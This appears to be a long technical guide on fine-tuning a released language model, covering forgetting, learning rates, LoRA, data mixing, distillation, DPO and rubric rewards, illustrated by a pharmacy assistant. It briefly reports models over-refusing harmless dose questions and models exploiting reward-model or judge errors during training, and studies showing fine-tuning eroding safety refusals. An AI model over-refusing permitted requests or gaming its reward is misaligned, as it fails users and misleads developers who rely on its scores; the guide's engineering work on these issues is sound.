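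SFT can also keep a model close to its original behaviour if the training examples are close to that behaviour. In the image experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

The same paper weakens one explanation for fragile behaviour, the finding that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. In its experiments, weights stayed unchanged because the number format was too coarse to record small updates. With a finer format, the model performed equally well and the changes were no longer confined to a small subnetwork.

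Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, using tests that included safety. After SFT on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests, while GRPO caused no loss. Chat quality is a large part of preference-trained behaviour, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended chat fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT but was 41.2% after GRPO.

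KL divergence was a weaker guide to forgetting in these experiments (correlation 0.52), and the version with the higher divergence sometimes forgot less. Chen and colleagues attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers, because removing the KL penalty or simplifying the algorithm usually made little difference to forgetting. They also found a more efficient substitute for reinforcement learning. At the start of each pass through the prompts, the current model writes new answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and SFT trains the model on those. This caused little or no forgetting, but training on answers the model wrote only once, at the beginning, still caused a lot.

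Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and the model has to succeed sometimes. AWS's guide, *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, suggests going straight to reinforcement learning only if the original model earns a positive reward on more than about 5% of attempts.

### Learning from examples on-policy

Many developers have example answers but no reward signal. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case, using one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, is also given the example answer in its prompt. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

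This works if the model makes good use of an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems without help and all of them with the matching example. It scored 70.6% on tool use after SDFT and 63.2% after SFT. Its average score on six older abilities was 65.5 before training, 65.4 after SDFT and 56.0 after SFT.

SDFT can also preserve behaviour that is missing from the training examples. Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, was fine-tuned on medical examples that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT kept responses nearly as long as before and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

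SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak to act as its own teacher and did worse than with SFT. Students also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that had a text in its prompt. It was hard to use SDFT to make large changes in how a model answers, such as training a non-reasoning model to reason step by step. If the pharmacy's model still refuses to give a dose when its prompt contains a good answer, SDFT will do little to change that.

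### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each update. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that the damage attributed to SFT in earlier comparisons came largely from these two settings.

In a repeat of the tool-use experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, SFT with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 scored 67.35% on the new task, and the average for older abilities fell from 64.97 to 54.26. With a gentler learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, it scored 66.32% and the average was 63.54. The gentler settings therefore scored one question lower on the 97-question tool-use test, but their average for older abilities was about 9.3 points higher. On a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 73.3 before fine-tuning,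 69.9 after it with the gentler settings and 40.1 after it with the harsher ones.

They also reran the Llama experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
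| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Changing the settings removed most of the forgetting in every row. GRPO still did better in some respects, especially at preserving the smaller model's abilities.

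The earlier teams also varied their settings. The SDFT paper tried three learning rates, but it kept whichever version did best on the new task, even if that version was only slightly better and had forgotten much more. Chen and colleagues tried a rate ten times lower in one experiment and found that it reduced forgetting but couldn't reach the same gain, even with more passes through the data. *RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it compared the best trade-offs each method achieved across many settings. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun its experiments.

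On-policy training also kept an advantage when the new task required a bigger change. On American bar exam questions, with settings chosen for both gain and retention, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, so a developer who can do only a few trial runs is less likely to ruin the model by choosing a bad one. For chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good and much simpler.

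The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. A low learning rate probably keeps the model near its starting distribution, which *RL's Razor* also recommends, though by a different method. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign during training and found none in the size of the weight changes or the loss on the new task. They don't list KL divergence on the new task among the metrics they tracked, so it is still worth measuring.

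For full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, learning rates between $1\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 16 are sensible starting points. A small batch gives more updates for the same data, which helps the model learn enough at a low rate. Lowering the rate works better than cutting the number of passes, because severe forgetting begins early in a run. These numbers don't suit every model. For SFT on Nova, AWS's guide recommends $5\times10^{-6}$ for full training and $1\times10^{-5}$ for LoRA, and warns that changing the default rate while mixing in Amazon's data is the most common cause of unstable training.

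### LoRA or full fine-tuning

LoRA only partly protects a model from forgetting. Biderman and colleagues summed up its reputation for protection in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. When Thinking Machines used LoRA to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of company documents in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the model learned less than with full fine-tuning and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

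*RL's Razor* offers a likely reason. LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes, and the size of weight changes was a poor predictor of forgetting. A small change can alter many answers if, for example, it affects how the model begins a reply.

LoRA is a good first choice for a modest dataset. It costs less than full fine-tuning, and AWS's guide says it performs nearly as well on most tasks and is less sensitive to poor settings. If the model loses general abilities, the guide suggests lowering the LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the weights LoRA adds. In one of AWS's tests, doubling the number of added weights only raised the medical reasoning score from 63.5% to 63.8%.

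LoRA can fall behind full fine-tuning on large datasets. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on answers to 400,000 reasoning prompts, LoRA finished 13% behind full fine-tuning on a mathematics competition. The learning-rate experiments by Joshi and colleagues covered only full fine-tuning, so they don't establish that LoRA would preserve old behaviour better than a well-tuned full run.

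### What to mix into the training data

A developer can also mix examples of what the model should keep doing into the new training material. Amazon sells this as part of Nova Forge. AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (March 2026) describes a test of it in which the model sorted customer reviews into 1,420 categories, with 14,511 reviews for training. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of right labels that the model found. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

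| Model and what it trained on | MMLU accuracy | F1 on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite, before training | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Nova 2 Lite, reviews alone | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nova 2 Lite, three parts reviews to one part Amazon's data | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, reviews alone | 0.004 | 0.55 |

Mixing in Amazon's data kept nearly all of the general score but lost about a third of the improvement on reviews. Qwen's accuracy of 0.004 is far below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, which means that the model had stopped giving answers that could be scored. In AWS's example, Qwen classified an algebra question as a customer review and labelled its emotion "neutral". The training had overwritten the way Qwen responded to instructions, and how much knowledge it lost is unknown. Some of Nova's fall to 0.47 may have the same cause.

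Amazon has an interest in the outcome, and AWS doesn't report the comparisons that would be most useful to a customer, which are a Qwen run with general data mixed in, a run at a lower learning rate and a run with a different mixing ratio. AWS recommends in its guide that customer data make up about half of the mix, and says that performance on the customer's task typically stays constant as the share of Amazon's data grows. In the review test, however, F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.50. The two may not be comparable, because the guide assumes a fixed amount of customer data and the mixed run may have used fewer reviews.

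Developers without access to a provider's training data can use the model's own answers as a substitute. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still behaved like Qwen3-8B. It had none of Qwen's training data, so it had Qwen3-8B answer the public prompts from Tülu 3 and used the answers as the "chat data" in the mix. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well, presumably because they were further from what the smaller model would have written.

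Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly and scored 85% on following instructions. Training on documents alone raised its accuracy on the questions to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score to 45%. When chat data made up 30% of the training mix, the model answered 36% of the questions correctly and scored 79% on following instructions. No proportion of chat data kept instruction-following at its original level.

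Even training a model only on its own answers did some harm. Thinking Machines separately found the same with Qwen3-32B, and suggests that small sampling errors accumulate. If a model opens 70% of its replies with a greeting, but eight of the ten replies in a batch happen to have one, training on that batch pushes the model towards 80%. The remaining replies in the dataset came from the old model, so they are now slightly off-policy for the new one.

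### Adding safety examples

Fine-tuning data needs separate examples of refusals, because ordinary chat prompts seldom call for them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made Llama models substantially safer with little effect on their general abilities. With too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The study started from base models, so it shows that SFT can instil refusals with a small number of examples, which is slightly different from preserving the refusals a released model already has.

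Newer tests suggest that developers should get the learning rate right first. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B without any safety examples. Its score on a test of refusing harmful prompts was 77.2 before training, 75.1 after SFT on chemistry at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, and 65.2 after SFT on bar exam questions at $5\times10^{-5}$. The tasks differed as well as the rates, so the rate may not explain the whole difference. Still, a two-point loss leaves much less to repair with safety examples than a twelve-point loss. None of these studies tested how much a few per cent of safety examples would add at a low learning rate.

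The pharmacy could collect a few hundred refusals from the released model, remove the unnecessary ones, and pair the rest with answers to harmless questions that use the same alarming words.

### Choosing which version to keep

A few trial runs produce several candidate models, and a developer who looks only at the new task will tend to keep the most damaged. Joshi and colleagues propose two other rules. Let $\Delta_L$ be the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in the average score for earlier abilities, which is usually negative. The first rule picks the version with the greatest sum, $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. The second sets a limit $\epsilon$ on forgetting and picks the greatest gain within it:

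$$\max\;\Delta_L \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta_R \le \epsilon$$

The figures in this table are invented. They describe five versions of the pharmacy's assistant, in percentage points.

| Version | Learning rate | Gain on new task | Average loss elsewhere | Gain minus loss | Loss on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 1 |
| B | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 19 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 2 |
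| C | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 24 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| D | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 26 | 9 | 17 | 20 |
| E | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 27 | 18 | 9 | 35 |

If the pharmacy judged only by the new task, it would keep E. It would keep C under the first rule. Under the second, it would keep B if the limit is 2 points and C if it is 5.

Both rules rely on an average, which can hide a large loss in one behaviour. The last column shows that C loses only 4 points on average but 11 on refusals. Similarly, in the chemistry experiment, the SFT version that the first rule chose had lost 1.4 points on average, but its score for following instructions had fallen by 9 while its programming score had risen by almost 6. The first rule also gives a point of refusals the same weight as a point of the new task, and few pharmacies would accept that trade. Setting a separate limit for each behaviour that matters avoids both problems.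 If the pharmacy limited the loss on refusals to 3 points, it would choose B whatever it decided about the average.

A developer who checks only multiple-choice tests could miss most of the damage from fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 3 to 8 points, while scores on tests where the model writes its own answer fell by 20 to 49 points.

Developers can find a good version in a few runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If the average loss exceeds 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. The developer keeps the version with the best sum, then tries the next batch size up at the same rate, and stops if that is no better. Joshi and colleagues checked this search against their full set of 21 SFT runs per task. It needed four runs,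 and found the best version for chemistry and tool use and one 2.7 points short of the best for the bar exam.

### Repairing a model after training

If the best version has still lost something, the developer can try to put it back. Thinking Machines did this for its company assistant with on-policy distillation, the method that large developers use to merge specialists, and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

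1. Keep a frozen copy of the released model as the teacher. The fine-tuned model is the student.
2. Give the student a general prompt that has nothing to do with the new material. The team used the Tülu 3 prompts again, without any company documents.
3. Let the student write an answer.
4. Have the teacher read that answer and report the probability it would have given each token at that point.
5. Score each token by the difference between the two log-probabilities, and use the score as the advantage in a reinforcement learning update:

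$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

6. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated student.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it only 0.05. The score is $\log(0.05/0.40)$, or −2.08, and the update makes that token less likely. If the student gives 0.20 and the teacher 0.60, the score is +1.10. When the two models agree, the score is zero and nothing changes. Because the teacher stays fixed and the answers are always new, later updates correct one that goes slightly wrong, which doesn't happen in SFT on a dataset of old answers.

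This raised instruction-following in the version trained with 30% chat data from 79% to 83%, compared with 85% in the untouched model. Knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. The team attributes this second gain to better chat ability, which seems plausible, since a model that follows the question more closely will answer more questions correctly.

The released model can serve as the teacher because it still has the behaviour that the student lost, and it can grade any text, including text it would never have written. It also makes up for the missing reward model to some extent. Rearranging the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

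$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z$$

so a model trained all the way to that optimum would contain the reward in its own probabilities. Real models only approximate this, and recovering the reward itself would also take the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Distillation sidesteps that by copying the result of the original preference training, so the developer needs no comparisons and no rater instructions.

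An independent test was less encouraging. The SDFT paper tried the same repair on Qwen2.5 7B after ordinary SFT, using general prompts.

| New task | Older abilities, untouched | After SFT | After repair | Instruction-following, untouched | After SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 65.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 74.3 | 35.3 | 52.9 |
| Tool use | 65.5 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 49.8 | 59.1 |
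| Medicine | 65.5 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 74.3 | 56.6 | 67.6 |

The repair barely affected the new skills, but it recovered only 45% to 81% of the average loss and left instruction-following well below its original level. Shenfeld and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the most out of this one, but their models had also degraded more before the repair. Thinking Machines reports repairing a model that had kept 79% through data mixing, and gives no result for the one that had fallen to 45%. Distillation makes sense as a finishing step after careful training.

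Which behaviours return also depends on the prompts used. The company assistant was repaired with chat prompts and evaluated with a test of precise instructions, which does not measure refusals, tone or flattery. A developer who wants to restore refusals should include prompts that the teacher refuses. It is best to leave out prompts about the new material, because the teacher was not trained on it and would score correct answers as unlikely.

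Another problem for the pharmacy is that the teacher still refuses to discuss paracetamol. Leaving out questions about medicines might protect the new behaviour, but refusals learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others, so the pharmacy would have to check for them afterwards. If the released model was too flattering, distillation will restore the flattery too. To get behaviour that the released model never had, the pharmacy has to supply its own preferences.

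## Running one's own preference training

Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to tell customers frankly, and without a lecture, that they have misread a label. The released model does this badly, so copying its answers won't help. If pharmacists can write a few hundred good replies, the pharmacy should first try supervised fine-tuning on those, which is simpler. Comparisons are worth collecting when people can judge replies much faster than they can write them. A pharmacist can pick the franker and kinder of two replies in seconds, but would need weeks to write a thousand replies. Unlike an example, a comparison also gives the model an answer to move away from.

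### Collecting the comparisons

1. Write a rating guide of a page or two. It should rank the qualities (accuracy before tact, tact before brevity), give worked examples, and tell raters what to do when both answers are bad.
2. Gather prompts from real use and set some aside as a test set before anyone rates anything. Keep near-copies of a question on the same side of the split.
3. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model that will go into training. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* warns that pairs unlike the model's own writing produce strange behaviour. It suggests either collecting pairs from the model itself or starting with a light round of SFT. OpenAI also recommends SFT on the preferred answers before DPO.
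4. Ask people or a judging model to choose the better answer in each pair. Show a judging model every pair in both orders, and set aside those where its choice changes.
5. Have two people rate the same 200 pairs separately, and compare their choices.
6. Train, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals.
7. Read the answers of each checkpoint to the test prompts, next to those of the released model.

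Checking whether experts agree can keep a team from wasting its whole budget. OpenAI advises reframing a task if experts with the same instructions and information don't reach the same answers. It also suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to see whether training against a grader works at all.

Agreement also gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair has a better answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability

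$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.73 when $p$ is 0.84. About 16% of single labels would then be wrong. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, describes a version of the DPO loss with a setting for this share. The correction assumes random mistakes, though, and two pharmacists who disagree about how blunt to be aren't making mistakes. Rewriting the guide is the better remedy for that.

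The gains from such corrections are small. In one set of tests in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025), ordinary DPO raised a model's win rate from 4.92% to 6.58%. DPO corrected for wrong labels raised it to 7.03%, and DPO corrected for wrong labels, over-optimisation and wordiness together raised it to 7.87%. Correcting for wordiness alone gave 6.19%, which is lower than ordinary DPO.

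### People or a judging model

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a model comparison less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more data helps only with noise. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but if a judge always prefers the longer answer, thousands of pairs teach the model that preference more firmly.

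AI judges favour their own writing, so the pharmacy should take its judge from a different model family than the assistant. The best-known bias in AI judges is towards longer answers. The pharmacy can test for this with pairs in which pharmacists preferred the shorter answer. If the judge gets most of those pairs wrong, the pharmacy can balance the training set so that the longer answer is preferred only half the time.

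Lambert cites work in which the best mix sent the hard pairs to people and most of the others to a model, but nobody has worked out the right balance for different fields. For the pharmacy, a sensible division would be to have a model judge every pair, then have pharmacists rate those on which its judgments were inconsistent, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to catch biases that the model applies consistently.

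### The DPO loss, and how a good answer can become less likely

DPO skips the reward model by writing each answer's reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels in a comparison, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

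Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. Now suppose instead that both log-probabilities fall, the chosen answer's by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6. The margin is $0.1 \times (-1+6) = 0.5$, so the loss is the same, although the chosen answer is 0.37 times as likely as it was before training.

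The training log shows the difference. The tool from Hugging Face records the scaled change for each side of the pair separately:

| | `rewards/chosen` | `rewards/rejected` | `rewards/margins` | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer rises | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both answers fall | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

A developer can't distinguish these runs by the loss and the margin alone. A negative value for the chosen answers is the warning sign, but it is also common, because DPO usually works more by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both kinds of answer losing probability in a small model while the separation between them improves.

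Preference training can make the chosen answer less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It can be harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers. But when they trained Llama 3 8B to answer a single prompt with "Sure" rather than "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as little as 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. Training pushes the model along the difference between the two answers, and when they are nearly alike, that difference contains little of what makes the chosen one good.

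The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make it refuse more with DPO. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a second model picked the better-written one. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. An outside developer trying to strengthen a released model's refusals would naturally build the same kind of dataset.

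Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs did the damage from the model's internal activations. With $h$ for the activation at each token, their score is

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\ \sum_k h^{-}_k\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^{+}_k\Big\|^2$$

where plus marks the chosen answer and minus the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Comparing the wording of the answers did not predict the damage. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. For the pharmacy, the cheapest version of this filter is to discard pairs in which both answers refuse, or neither does, before paying anyone to rate them.

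Developers can also change the loss. The simplest change adds an SFT term on the chosen answers, which prevented the drop in refusals but raised the rate less than filtering did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes a variant called DPOP, which subtracts

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

inside the square brackets of the DPO loss. The term is zero unless the chosen answer has lost probability. With $\lambda$ at 5, the example in which both answers fall would have a margin of $0.1 \times (5-5)$, or zero, and its loss would return to 0.69.

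In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that when DPO lowers the total log-probability of a chosen answer, a few tokens account for much of the drop. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10, which makes that token some 22,000 times less likely. This helps explain why DPO often improves answers despite making the chosen ones less probable. The researchers penalise any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, so that probability doesn't shift to other text. They report that this improved the trade-off between chat quality and performance on general benchmarks.

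### DPO, a reward model or a rubric

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new answer, which can come from a reward model or from a judge that checks the answer against written criteria.

| | DPO on fixed pairs | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Reinforcement learning with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts and rated pairs | Prompts, and rated pairs to train the reward model, unless a public one fits | Prompts and a list of criteria for each |
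| Computation | No new answers during training | New answers and scores throughout | New answers and judge calls throughout |
| Main instability | The chosen answer loses probability | The model exploits errors in the reward model | The model exploits the judge or gaps in the criteria |

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,000 real user prompts and a public reward model. For DPO, each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 53.2% when the model wrote all its answers before training, to 81.6% when it wrote fresh answers after every ten updates, and to 83.1% when it wrote them at every update. GRPO reached 75.2%. On competition mathematics, all the methods that used fresh answers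 scored between 57% and 59%, compared with 53.7% for DPO on answers written before training.

Those win rates come from an AI judge. A second judge gave lower rates but broadly agreed on the ranking. The freshness of the answers evidently mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), GRPO consistently beat DPO on the same prompts and checks, which also fits if the DPO pairs weren't refreshed during training.

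A small team can therefore keep DPO's simple loss while repeatedly generating answers, scoring them and training. A single extra round probably won't help much, though. In the instruction-following tests below, repeated DPO sometimes helped a little and sometimes did slightly worse.

Most leading recipes no longer use DPO, but Lambert argues on Interconnects that it will still work for people starting to build a recipe. He thinks large developers gain less from it because their earlier training leaves fewer flaws to fix. In his teaching slides, he estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance of full RLHF, though this is an experienced practitioner's judgment, not a measurement.

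### Scoring against written rubrics

A rubric turns a judgement of quality into several narrower ones. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, $v_j = 1$ or $0$, and each criterion has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for faults. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

For a question about paracetamol, the pharmacy might give 5 points for stating the dose on the packet, 3 for warning about other products that contain the drug, and 2 for correcting the customer's mistake plainly, and deduct 2 for empty praise. An answer that states the dose, corrects the mistake and includes empty praise scores $(5+2-2)/10$, or 0.5. Pharmacists can read these criteria and argue about them, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. Where a program can check a criterion, such as the dose, it should replace the judge for that criterion.

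Rubrics can also produce the labels for DPO. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trained a judge, Rubric-RM, to write and apply rubrics, and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduced an improved judge, Rubric-ARM. Both papers tested the labels on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The IFEval benchmark measures how well a model follows precise format instructions, and InfoBench covers more open-ended ones.

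| Training | IFEval | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| SFT on another model's answers | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| DPO, labels from UltraFeedback, a public dataset | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| DPO, labels from a general AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| DPO, labels from Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| DPO, labels from Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| DPO, labels from Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 |

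The papers promote rubrics, but their weaker results are just as useful to an outside developer. Training on labels from a general judge left the model worse on both tests than no training. Carelessly written rubrics may do no better. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) concludes that robust gains depend on how developers build the criteria and combine them with other signals.

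The judge can be cheap. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics and up to 12 judges. Three expensive models then scored the results. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of those three, and $0.45 with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B. Models trained with Gemma as the judge came within 0.01 points of the best available result on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer.

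Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer can't count on finding an equally good judge at the first attempt. A judge's agreement with the expensive models didn't reliably predict how well the model it trained would score. On one medical test, GPT-oss 20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT-oss scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Very poor judges made models worse, and the smallest Qwen3 model ended well below its starting point with one of them.

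Letting a model grade itself is risky. Qwen3 8B scored lower after training than before when the judge was a copy of itself, even though that judge agreed reasonably well with the expensive judges. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that self-grading lowered costs and improved results on hard questions from the same medical benchmark. Nobody has explained the difference, and an independent judge costs so little that the pharmacy has no reason to take the risk.

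### Reward over-optimisation

In 2023, Gao and colleagues described how, as a model trains against a learned reward, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure rises at first and then falls. Quality falls because the model has begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Over-optimisation can still occur without a separate reward model. DPO uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities as an implicit reward, and Im and colleagues describe likelihood displacement as over-optimisation of that reward. Over-optimisation can also occur with rubrics. If the pharmacy's criteria reward a warning about other products, the assistant may learn to add one to every answer, even where it is irrelevant, such as in answers about plasters.

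Only a measure that plays no part in training can reveal when a rising reward no longer means a better model. Suppose a pharmacy fine-tunes a released model, and the reward at four checkpoints is 0.60, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.84, while pharmacists prefer the tuned model to the released one on 52%, 61%, 66% and 58% of test questions. The pharmacy should keep the third checkpoint, even though the fourth has a higher reward. If pharmacists can't rate every checkpoint, a judge model from another family can do most of the rating, as long as people check the finalists. OpenAI recommends tracking each grader's score separately, which shows when a model is improving on one criterion at the expense of another.

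A stronger KL penalty and early stopping both slow the drift. Mixing in tasks with checkable answers may also help. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both chat and mathematics, it did better on chat than a model trained on the chat reward alone.

### The original developer's preferences

A released model already reflects the preferences in someone else's rating guide, which the pharmacy has never seen. New preference training builds on those preferences without erasing them.

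Suppose the released model answers a question about the maximum dose 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. To raise that to 90%, training has to multiply the odds of answering by 891, whose natural logarithm is 6.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this takes a reward gap of 0.68, which corresponds to raters preferring the answer 66% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, they would have to prefer it 99.9% of the time. A cautiously high $\beta$ can therefore leave the model refusing most of the time even when almost all the pharmacy's raters prefer the answer.

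The pharmacy first has to obtain an answer to compare. Eight samples would include at least one answer only 8% of the time. The pharmacy can put the approved dosage in the prompt while collecting answers and remove it for training, or it can first use a little SFT to teach the model to answer. The resulting pairs each contain an answer and a refusal, which differ clearly. The dataset also needs pairs in which the refusal is preferred, such as those for questions about a lethal dose.

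If the release includes a base checkpoint, the pharmacy can roughly estimate where its pharmacists' preferences conflict with the original training. The post-trained model's log-probability for an answer, minus the base model's, suggests how strongly the original training favoured that answer. The pairs to collect more of, and to check first after training, are those where the pharmacists prefer the answer with the lower difference.

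Public preference datasets add another set of tastes, those of their labelers. Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, comes with three such datasets ready to use, including UltraFeedback. In the table above, training on UltraFeedback's labels improved the model's open-ended answers but made it worse at following precise instructions.

### A budget

Lambert estimates that InstructGPT used about 100,000 comparisons and Tülu 3 about a million. The table shows what datasets of these sizes, and of two sizes that might suit the pharmacy, would cost at his prices per comparison.

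| Comparisons | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, for testing and checking the judge | $1,000 to $10,000 or more | Under $10 |
| 5,000, for training on one quality | $5,000 to $50,000 or more | Under $50 |
| 100,000, as for InstructGPT | $100,000 to $1 million or more | Under $1,000 |
| 1 million, as for Tülu 3 | $1 million to $10 million or more | Under $10,000 |

Pharmacists' time will cost more than the lower figures. A reasonable plan is to buy the 1,000 human comparisons and get the 5,000 from a model, for between $1,000 and $10,000. Spending the whole sum on human training labels would be a mistake, because the pharmacy would have no way to check whether the training had worked.

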